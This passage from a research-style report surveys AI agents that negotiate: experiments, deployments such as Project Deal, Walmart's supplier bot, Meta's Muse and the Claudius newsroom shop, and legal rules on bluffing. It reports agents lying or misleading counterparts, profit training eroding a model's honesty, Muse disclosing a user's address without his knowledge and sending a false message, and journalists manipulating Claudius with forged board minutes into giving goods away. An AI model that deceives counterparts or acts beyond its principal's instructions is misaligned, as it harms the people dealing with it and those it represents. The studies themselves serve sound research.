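| Only the buyer knows both | 32–37% | buyer 1.0–1.3 | seller 2.4–2.7 |
| Each knows only its own | 40–53% | seller 1.0–1.4, buyer 1.5–1.8 | seller 1.4–1.9, buyer 1.7–2.1 |

The informed agents usually made misleading claims rather than false ones, but some did lie. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread told a buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time. It later said it couldn't go below $2.30, and got $2.30. An even split would have put the price at $1.98.

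The measured rate of outright lying depends on the judge. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave sellers a score of 0 about 3 per cent of the time, GLM 5.2 did so 13 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 25 per cent of the time. One researcher scored 20 negotiations by hand and was stricter than all three, so the main figures probably understate lying. Comparisons between experiments are more reliable, because GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 ranked the study's 16 experiments by honesty in almost the same order.

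The judges agreed less about credulity, and a buyer that sounds trusting may not be acting on what it was told. In a negotiation over bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully told the buyer that its minimum was $1.20. The buyer, which had just offered $1.40, did not challenge the claim or use it to bargain, but raised its offer to $1.55 and paid that.

### Why the uninformed side did better

In the standard models of one-sided information, the informed party gets most of the surplus. A seller who knows that a buyer will pay $2.55 can insist on a price just below that. But with all five language models, whichever side knew less got more than half of the surplus.

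The offers show why. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55. Based on the average offers Miceli-Barone and colleagues report, a buyer who knows the seller's limit opens at about $1.76. One who doesn't know it opens at about $1.39, too low for the seller to accept. The uninformed buyer then makes larger concessions but starts so low that the final price is still only about $1.96, compared with $2.07 when both know both limits. About two-thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's limit. The informed sellers opened slightly lower than usual and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them keener to settle.

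Their misleading messages didn't help them either. When GPT-5.2 bargained without messages, informed sellers got a better price, by about 8 per cent of the surplus. In the other three conditions, removing the messages made no clear difference.

This may not hold against other opponents. Each model faced only itself, so a seller that tends to concede to an extreme opening offer always met a buyer likely to make one. The untrained version of the small model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show the reversal.

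### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with its share of the surplus, or nothing if there was no deal. The reward included no term for honesty. They trained some versions only as buyers or only as sellers against the untrained model, and others in both roles against themselves. They used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO.

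Training got the agents much better prices. When they had the same information as in training, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the surplus, which would be 90 on the used car with a surplus of 200. Trained sellers raised it by 35 per cent of the surplus with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so its untrained customers lost money on average. The share of negotiations it closed also fell by 28 percentage points after training.

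Honesty fell at the same time, by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by 0.44 and 0.72 for the two trained sellers. The untrained model had scored about 2, which means it withheld information but didn't mislead. The larger models in the table scored much lower without this training, so profit training made the small model more like them.

Some of the measured fall in honesty may reflect the sellers' prices rather than their words. In one example, the untrained and trained sellers of a bag of salt open with nearly identical bland messages about finding a fair price. The untrained seller asks $5.50, and the trained one asks $7.00 from a buyer whose limit is $6.17. The judge scored the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0.

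Messages still affected the trained agents' results, though not always in the same way. Without them, the CISPO buyer lost almost all its price advantage in the condition it had trained for, but the GRPO buyer lost none. The CISPO seller kept its high prices but made far fewer deals, and its deal rate fell from 63 to 2.5 per cent when it didn't know the buyer's limit.

More profit also didn't require a fixed amount of dishonesty. When the researchers changed how they scaled the reward, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 points instead of 0.36, while its effect on the price shrank only from 46 to 40 per cent of the surplus.

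When neither side knew the other's limit, training made sellers 0.4 to 0.65 points less credulous but buyers about 0.1 points more credulous. When one model trained in both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer deals went through, which wasted up to 14 per cent more of the surplus.

The loss of honesty appeared at every price level tested, from a few dollars to $10,000, but only in this one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also trained a seller for profit, but did not measure whether what it told buyers was true. The study measured profit, rule-breaking and how well the seller matched products to buyers. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter seller's share of the available list-price margin from 18 to 43 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

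### Hiding demand from a supplier

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a more complicated deal, in which a retailer and a supplier agree on both a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40. A retailer with high demand might pretend demand is low so the supplier asks for less money.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played this game against themselves. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then classified the buyers' messages. The figures are average shares of a buyer's messages in a negotiation:

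| | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful about demand | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Withheld it | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Misstated it | 4.0% | 1.4% |

High-demand buyers misstated their type most often, as theory predicts. When the classifier also saw the private reasoning, it found high-demand buyers posing as low-demand ones in 13.8 per cent of their turns, and low-demand buyers doing the reverse in 1.3 per cent. The 13.8 per cent figure suggests that buyers often planned to hide their demand without stating anything false. Flagship models posed as the other type in 11.1 per cent of turns, and the weakest models did so in 4.5 per cent.

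These rates look low compared with the rate of misleading claims in *Used Car Salesbots?*, but lying is less profitable here. The retailer sells each unit for 60 and the supplier makes it for 30. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which creates a surplus of about 2,160. With low demand, the best order is 40 units, which creates about 960. If the two split the surplus evenly, an honest high-demand buyer earns 1,080. A high-demand buyer who pretends demand is low gets a cheaper contract but has only 40 units to sell, and earns about 720.

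Posing is profitable only if the buyer would get less than about a fifth of the surplus whether or not it poses. In theory, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13 per cent, so it should pose more often. Language models playing impatient buyers got about 40 per cent, and high-demand buyers posed least in that condition, in 9.2 per cent of turns. Liang and Xu count this as a departure from theory. But with a share that large, telling the truth was probably more profitable, so the low rate doesn't show that the models would be honest when honesty costs money.

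The study also compares agents' public messages with their private reasoning, pooling buyers and sellers. In 56.5 per cent of turns, an agent appealed to fairness while reasoning only about its own interest. Agents hid or understated their profit in 14.1 per cent of turns, claimed a constraint that didn't exist in 9.4 per cent, and falsely called an offer final in 0.7 per cent.

The first figure is weak evidence of deception. An agent may propose an even split only because it expects the other side to accept, but the split is still even. An invented constraint is much closer to a lie. The classifier assigned all these labels, no people have checked them, and Liang and Xu call them exploratory. They still give some idea of what a judge who reads only the public messages will miss.

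### Feigned interest and feigned desperation

Negotiating programs were misleading each other well before the current models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents divide a set of books, hats and balls, with the value of each item private to each agent. The agents were first trained to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitation-trained model and were rewarded for the value of the items they got.

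The researchers found that agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, then gave it up as a "compromise", without being programmed to do so. They point out that an agent trained only to imitate people is unlikely to send a deceptive message, because the people in the data were mostly honest, but such a message can still earn a high reward. Training for profit in *Used Car Salesbots?* also encourages deception.

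The trick resembles the simulated buyer's feint of taking an apple it doesn't want so that the seller will charge less for an orange, since both conceal what the agent really wants. But the simulated buyer has to walk to the apple, and it chooses the feint by calculating what the seller will believe. The 2017 agent only talks. Some versions simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing a message, which requires predicting the other side's words but not modelling its beliefs. An agent can therefore learn, from rewards alone, a move that looks like theory of mind. Lewis and colleagues describe examples of the trick but don't say how common it was.

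In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, and its payoffs against an ordinary GPT-4 rose by 20 per cent. This shows that GPT-4 made concessions in response to a plea it couldn't check, but not that it would fake desperation without being told to. Telling it to be cunning and insulting was riskier. In the version of the Ultimatum Game with counter-offers, the insulting player usually got the larger share when there was a winner, but so many games ended without a deal that its average payoff hardly changed.

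### Shading, discounting and exploitation

Theory predicts that bargainers will shade their offers, with buyers bidding less than the most they would pay and sellers asking more than the least they would accept. Language models clearly do this. In the uniform double auction, a buyer's bid should move by two-thirds of any change in its reservation price. None of these studies reports how far models' bids move, so the size of the effect is unknown. It can't be estimated from the near-perfect deal rates in *Used Car Salesbots?* either, because some price always suited both sides.

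The prediction that listeners will ignore unsupported claims is less accurate. It fits GPT-5.2, whose prices mostly stayed the same without messages, but not the GPT-4 that gave in to begging. When Liang and Xu removed the messages, the buyers' average share rose only from 53.5 to 54.8 per cent, but individual models changed more. GPT-4o-mini buyers went from 39.8 to 64.1 per cent, while Gemini-3-Flash buyers fell from 51.4 to 45.9. People also tend to believe biased messages too much or too little, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether language models share these biases.

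Models respond to whether a claim can be checked. In *Verification Required* (2026), a study of persuasion rather than haggling, listeners became more suspicious and pessimistic as claims became less credible. When listeners could verify whatever the speaker chose to reveal, the speaker largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. Leaving facts out didn't always work, because listeners became more sceptical when the speaker omitted a lot.

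Whether lying helps the liar is less clear. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents deceived by default, and that explicit permission made them deceive more but not win more often. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 negotiations over several issues and found that the side that lied more got a slightly larger share. A typical difference in lying was associated with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the gains, or about 4 in the used-car example. This is only a correlation, and tougher negotiators may both lie more and concede less.

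The prediction that the better modeller exploits the weaker one has the least support. In the simulations, an agent that reasons more deeply wins because it knows what its opponent will infer. The informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* knew their opponent's exact limit and still did worse. But both sides were the same model, so this tests better information, not deeper reasoning. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cosentino and colleagues in which language models built accurate models of their opponents but didn't win concessions with them.

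Stronger models often get better terms from weaker ones, but the cause could be firmer offers or better arithmetic. *Verification Required* also found that models good at persuading tended to be poor at judging other speakers' claims, whereas in the simulations the same theory of mind produces both deception and scepticism. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that bluffs well will also recognise a bluff.

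### Agents that meet again

In most of these negotiations, the agents may exchange several offers, but they start the next deal with no memory of the last one. The experiments therefore can't test whether a receiver refuses early offers to build a reputation for toughness, or whether a regular supplier becomes more truthful about each month's costs while still hiding its lowest acceptable margin. They also can't test the random-sender disguise, in which the sender profits from a false belief over many later rounds. The ten-round Ultimatum Game by Guan and colleagues doesn't settle these questions, because falling offers alone don't show that an agent had a plan.

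One experiment does carry memory from one negotiation to the next. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate a series of projects, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents rated how far they trusted one another, and only these ratings carried over. The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations. Identifying it raised the rate of agreement only when their instructions explained how to use the ratings, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

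In the simulations, an agent that identifies its opponent's type automatically acts on that knowledge, but these language models often didn't. But a deceptive seller may be harder to spot than the saboteur, because it wants a sale at a high price and keeps agreeing to deals, whereas the saboteur wanted the talks to fail. A direct test of the disguise would have two language models play the 12-round game with full memory of earlier rounds while researchers record their private reasoning. They could then see whether the sender planned its generous opening offer, and whether the receiver stopped refusing because of it.

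## Where do AI agents already bargain, and what has happened?

### An office market run by agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what they had earned and spent.

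The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting anyone. They had more than 500 items to sell and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods in person. In one deal, a buyer's agent announced that it could spend up to $100 on a bike. A seller's agent asked $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent proposed $55, and they settled on $65. The buyer's agent got this discount despite revealing its budget, while some simulated buyers that revealed theirs paid more than the list price.

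Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants carried out only the deals made in one of the all-Opus versions, and they didn't know which version it was until they had answered a survey.

In the mixed versions, people represented by Opus agents completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku agents. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two versions. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. An item would cost about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a large difference when the median price was $12. Anthropic warns that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better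 at finding good opportunities.

Part of the advantage came from the opening price. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. The receiver in the Ultimatum Game has no competitors, so the game can't reproduce the bidding that raised the Opus agent's price.

People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. At least 20 would have had to agree before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the survey could have missed a modest preference for Opus. The survey also showed people the results of all four versions, whereas someone with a single agent sees only one result and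 wouldn't know that another model had sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 instead of $38.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less.

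The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, arranging a free day out with a dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person chatting online.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, the market wasn't especially competitive, and only 52 people finished the survey. Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should operate without any human approval, as these did.

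Every agent was also a Claude model, and a stronger model may not have the same advantage over another company's model. Liang and Xu found that against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But when leading models from different companies bargained, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27 per cent as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent as a seller and 67 per cent as a buyer.

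### Negotiating with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues explain in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiating, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart gave these negotiations to a chatbot made by Pactum, which negotiates with the suppliers' human staff. Fortune had already named Walmart as a Pactum customer in 2021.

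Packative, a packaging business, gives figures that it credits to the *Harvard Business Review*'s account of the project. In a three-month pilot with 89 suppliers, Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20 per cent and reached it with 64 per cent. It then extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa. About 68 per cent agreed to new terms, which saved Walmart around 3 per cent on average and gave it 35 more days to pay. The results aren't independent, since DeWitt worked at Walmart. The account also dates from 2022, so it offers little evidence about today's language models. Liang and Xu report that Walmart now uses language-model agents from Pactum for its small contracts.

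The figures also leave out what the changes cost the suppliers. Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year and makes a profit of $10,000. A 3 per cent price cut takes $3,000 of that. If the supplier borrows at 8 per cent a year, waiting another 35 days for its money costs it about another $770. It may still prefer this to losing the contract, or get something else in return, but we can't work out from Walmart's savings how the two sides divided the surplus. Packative does report that about three-quarters of small suppliers preferred the bot to a person. A Thunderbird School of Global Management case study of Walmart and the shipping company Maersk found savings at both, but also difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers.

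Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's system can agree on restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, a person approves the final agreement.

### Bots that haggle with customers

Some bots bargain with shoppers instead of suppliers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Nibble, which haggles with customers of the fashion retailer ASOS, and a language-model agent on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China. Liang and Xu identify the Xianyu agent as FishBargain, which bargains for individual sellers. Both papers cite these systems as examples of AI bargaining in real markets, not as evidence of how well it works.

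Fu and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI bargainer by having them play ten rounds of a bargaining game against either another person or a GPT-based agent, with new partners and roles each round. The first player proposed a split of 100 points. The second player could accept it or make a counter-offer. If the first player refused the counter-offer, they made a final offer. Each further offer reduced the first player's payoff to 60 per cent of its previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

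Backward induction gives the first player 84 points. That player could keep all 100 in the third stage, so it will accept 60 in the second, which leaves 40 for the other player. Those 40 points are worth 16 in the first stage, so the other player will accept an opening offer of 16.

People offered less to the AI than to another person. They were about as willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person, but more willing when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. If shoppers behave the same way, they may accept a high price more readily from an agent that bargains for an individual seller than from one that seems to bargain only for itself.

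The same paper cites a repeated Ultimatum Game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people. A bot that learns what to offer from human refusals could therefore offer too little once customers know it is a bot.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out that online shops usually charge fixed prices, while people still haggle in places such as eBay, Facebook Marketplace, wholesale trade and freight. An agent that waits for a phone's price to drop below $500 and then buys it hasn't negotiated, because the shop would have charged anyone that price.

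When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, it said that Muse could fill out forms for users and "negotiate on their behalf" (Winnipeg Free Press, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Meta says Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within six weeks (NPR, *AI agents can save you money*, 2026). Meta also says people use it most for shopping. Surveys suggest that shoppers still prefer to complete the purchase themselves.

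NPR describes a user in Houston, Bob Lindsey, whose agent, Muse, noticed that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. The shop refused to match the lower price. Muse suggested asking for a one-time exception, and the shop refunded $54.11. Muse also phoned companies to cancel one of Lindsey's subscriptions and negotiate another down, which together saved about $500 a year. These are one satisfied customer's results and don't show how often such requests succeed.

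Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. The agent accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late at night, the agent sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" although Robb wasn't there. A test that recorded only deals and prices would have counted this as a success. The false message resembles the invented house move in Project Deal, and the agent may likewise have been writing what a human seller would normally say.

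Retailers can also keep such agents out. *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that access varies by retailer and that Amazon blocks outside agents.

### A shop that gave its stock away

In late 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude-based agent called Claudius run a small shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Nearly 70 journalists tried to talk it out of charging them, according to Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, which To Vima republished.

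One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. But another journalist then cited a made-up company rule to tell Claudius to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then, it had lost more than $1,000.

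Anthropic upgraded the model from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent as chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused to lower its prices. Then the first reporter produced forged minutes in which the shop's board suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The journalists changed the lowest price Claudius would accept by persuading it that its principal wanted something else. A receiver in the Ultimatum Game can't do this, because the sender's threshold is fixed. An agent could have an excellent model of what buyers will pay and still lose money through this kind of persuasion.

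The developers told Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as conversations filled its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The model also had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic's customers use. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which also covers the company's own shops, attributes many of the problems to training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

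In Anthropic's shops, the chief executive agent reduced discounts by about 80 per cent. But it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled refunds. Making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better and greatly improved its dealings with honest customers, though staff could still trick it.

### How closely do these cases resemble the repeated game?

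The real cases differ in how far they share the game's fixed partners and full memory:

| Setting | Do the same parties meet again? | Who could remember earlier deals? |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal | Rarely as agents, often as colleagues | Mainly the employees, since the market lasted a week |
| Supplier negotiations | Yes, when terms come up for renewal | The buyer's software and the supplier |
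| Haggling bots | Sometimes in a shop, rarely in a second-hand sale | The shop or platform, and regular customers |
| Consumer agents | Often with a subscription company, rarely with a private buyer | The user's agent and the company |
| Newsroom shop | Yes, for three weeks | The customers, and Claudius within limits |

If Project Deal's 186 deals had fallen randomly among its 2,346 possible pairs of participants, only about seven would have been between a pair that had already traded. The agents therefore had little chance to build reputations with each other, but the people they represented had reputations to protect. One employee asked for a friendly approach because the other traders were coworkers and he didn't want them to see him as a haggler.

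Supplier negotiations come closest to the game. MIT CTL reports that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. The system may have learned how little each supplier would accept, as a sender does in the game, although falling costs could also explain the lower prices. A supplier that accepts a 3 per cent cut in each of three negotiations ends up with a price 8.7 per cent below the original, so it has a reason to refuse a cut it could afford. Refusing needn't end the relationship, since Pactum lets companies reopen talks with one click with suppliers that declined. Comparing the second offers with the first would show whether refusing gets a supplier better terms.

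A company can also learn from negotiating with many suppliers, while each supplier sees only its own negotiation. According to Human Progress, which cites a book by Van Hoek and Mary Lacity, one bot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. Suppose it asks 1,000 suppliers for a 2 per cent price cut and another 1,000 for 4 per cent, and 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second agree. The difference in acceptance rates is very unlikely to be chance, and the company learns that asking for the larger cut raises its average saving from 1.36 to 2.48 per cent.

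With consumer agents, the other side may have this advantage. If thousands of people use Muse to negotiate the same subscription, the company gets thousands of chances to study how one model bargains. It could even open its own Muse account and practise against it. A disguised sender needs an accurate model of the receiver, and that might be fairly easy to get when the receiver is a widely used agent.

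Customers could also learn from each other's deals. A single customer who gets an offer of 0.4 and then one of 0.2 can't tell whether the sender is random or disguised. But if ten customers compared records and found that each had received 0.4 and then 0.2, the chance of a random sender making those ten second offers would be about 1 in 26 billion. They would need a record of every offer, including the ones their agents refused.

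## What should be required of an agent that bargains for someone?

Suppose an agent is allowed to pay up to 1,000 for a used car, and the dealer asks for the buyer's limit. If the agent lies and says 880, the buyer might pay less, at the dealer's expense. So an agent can't always get the best deal for the person it bargains for while being honest with the other side.

Such a lie can also lose the deal, but it pays often enough that someone has to decide whether the agent may tell it.

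Loyalty can conflict with fairness even when nobody lies. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to help everyone, not just their principals, get a book they liked (Colliander, *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 2026). Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home (凤凰网, *未来买东西不用自己砍价？*, 2026). That is generous if the principal agreed to it, but a principal who only wanted a good book could fairly complain.

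### Bluffing, silence or candour

One position is that agents should be free to bluff about their principal's limit, as people do. Todd, writing for lawyers in Washington, D.C., describes negotiation as posturing that often involves some deception and notes that the professional rules permit "a degree of guile".

The best argument for this is that an honest agent can be misunderstood when everyone else bluffs. Suppose sellers have learned that buyers understate their limits by a tenth. They take a claim of 900 to mean a limit of 1,000, so a buyer who truthfully says 900 may face a price they can't pay. If the same buyer says 810, the seller works out the correct limit, 900.

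This works only if the listener knows the convention. A first-time car buyer may not, and GPT-4 made concessions when another copy of itself faked desperation. A bluff gains the principal nothing if the listener fully discounts it, so a bluff that helps the principal usually does so by fooling somebody. It may also be hard to teach a model to bluff only about limits, since the small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest overall.

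A stricter rule would let agents withhold information but forbid them to say anything false. The car buyer's agent could offer 840 and turn down 940 without stating a limit. The dealer could then rely on what the agent said, so a true claim, such as having a written quote from another dealer, would be more useful to the buyer.

Principals seem to lose little when their agents don't lie. In *PieArena*, the side that lied more got a slightly larger share, but this was only a correlation. Colliander reports that in Project Swap, ruthlessness improved an agent's result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading the agent from Haiku to Opus improved it by about six times as much.

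But declining to answer a question can reveal a client's limit. Suppose the dealer asks, "Could your client pay 950?" An honest "no" would help a client whose limit is 900. If agents answer "no" for such clients but decline to answer for those who could pay 950, the dealer can take declining as a "yes". To protect clients who could pay 950, agents must decline the question for every client, including those whom an honest "no" would help.

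A negotiator can also mislead without making a false statement. The State Bar of Arizona discusses a lawyer negotiating compensation for an injured client who learns from a new prognosis that the expected medical costs won't arise. The other side's lawyer plainly still believes they will, and it isn't clear whether the first lawyer must correct the mistake or may stay silent. The disguised sender in the Ultimatum Game deceives the receiver entirely through its offers, so a rule about statements wouldn't cover that kind of deception.

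Full candour would require each agent to reveal its principal's true limit. The argument for it is that secrecy prevents some worthwhile deals. In the uniform double auction, shading prevents 44 per cent of worthwhile trades. If both agents gave their true limits to a neutral program that set the price at the midpoint, all of those trades could go ahead.

However, the principal can lie to the agent. A buyer who knows that the program will split the difference has a reason to give it a limit of 900 instead of the true limit of 1,000, and the agent will then honestly report a false limit. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies to the principals as it would if they bargained in person. Candour on only one side is worse, because a dealer who learns that the buyer can pay 1,000 can ask for that amount while keeping their own minimum of 800 secret.

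The easiest of these rules to defend as a minimum is that the agent may stay silent but may not make false statements. The principal keeps the limit private and loses only what lying would have gained. The agent should also decline the same questions for every client and correct any mistake its own words have caused. It can be more open about matters such as delivery dates, where exchanging information may reveal a trade that suits both sides.

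### What Anthropic is asking lawyers

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander's account of the report, the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome. Its agents might haggle over prices, settle disputes with customer services or negotiate a salary. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the ideas may never become policy.

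One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. This could reassure a dealer that the agent has authority to buy. But if the document contained the 1,000 limit, showing it to the dealer would reveal the limit. The document would need one part for the dealer, with the task and the rules, and a private part with the prices. The dealer's part could also include a promise to make no false statements, though this would mean little unless the dealer could do something about a breach.

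Anthropic was also weighing how often an agent should consult its principal, and how suspicious it could be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The simulations offer some help with the second question. The DoM 2 receiver did worst when it mistook a simple sender for a random one, because its assumptions excluded the kind of sender it actually faced. An agent that starts out unsure what it is facing, and includes simple explanations among the possibilities it considers, should avoid that mistake.

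### When the agent's deal binds its principal

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under its section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *Automated transaction*, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The agents that Anthropic used in Project Deal never went back to their principals for approval, but under section 14 that alone wouldn't stop their deals from being contracts. Someone whose agent buys a snowboard identical to one they already own can't cancel the purchase just because they didn't review it first.

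Section 9 of the Act treats what a person's electronic agent does as that person's own act. If a shop's computer automatically orders goods when stock runs low, the order counts as the shop's.

That computer follows fixed rules, whereas a language model might agree to pay 1,100 when its principal has set a limit of 1,000. Under the Act, the effect of such an agreement depends on the circumstances and on other law. In ordinary agency law, a counterpart who reasonably believes that an agent has authority can often hold the principal to the deal. The buyer may therefore have to pay the 1,100 if the dealer never saw the limit.

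### What lawyers may say about price

Lawyers also bargain for other people, and their professional rules address bluffing. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* follows the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1. A lawyer may not lie to other people about the law or a material fact, meaning one that could affect their decision. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer relevant facts, but they must disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rules prevent it.

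Under the official comment on the rule, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept don't, by convention, count as statements of material fact. So a lawyer buying the car could probably say "my client won't go above 880" when the limit is 1,000, but couldn't invent a quote of 860 from another dealer.

The bar association's ethics committee made the same distinction in a 2006 opinion, which ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* describes as giving lawyers some leeway but setting a limit. *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024) repeats an example in which a lawyer misstates a cost that the lawyer knows will be only $20 per employee. That is a false statement of material fact, which statements about negotiating goals or a willingness to compromise usually are not.

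States differ in how much they allow. Under the association's own comment, which PLI quotes in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, claims about an acceptable settlement are "ordinarily" exempt. The Kansas comment omits that word, which leaves less room for exceptions. The Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct are stricter and forbid any knowingly false statement of fact, material or not. Their comment also treats some half-truths and misleading omissions as misrepresentations.

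These rules bind lawyers, not shopping software, and their test of knowledge would be hard to apply to agents. They forbid only statements that the lawyer knows to be false, and it is hard to say whether an agent in Project Deal "knew" its claim was untrue when it invented a house move. A rule for agents would be easier to apply if it required every factual claim to have a source, such as a saved quote or something the principal said.

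### When the customer is a consumer

Consumer law gives a shop's agent less freedom than Rule 4.1 gives a lawyer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the business didn't intend to mislead them.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about matters such as the price, or a supposed price advantage, if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision. A claim can break this rule even if it is literally true. The directive also bans falsely telling consumers that an offer will last only a very short time to rush them into a decision. The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar rules and covers traders who act through someone else.

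A business can't easily avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A shop's haggling bot that invents a rival customer would probably break all these laws. It's less clear whether the bot breaks them by saying "I can't go below 900" when it could accept 850. Lawyers treat such a claim as a conventional bluff, but a consumer might reasonably believe it. The same laws don't restrict a consumer's agent that bluffs to the shop, although general fraud law can still apply if the agent invents facts. Holding the shop to a higher standard is somewhat reasonable, because it may run the same bot in thousands of negotiations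 and learn which claims work.

### Limits, secrets and facts

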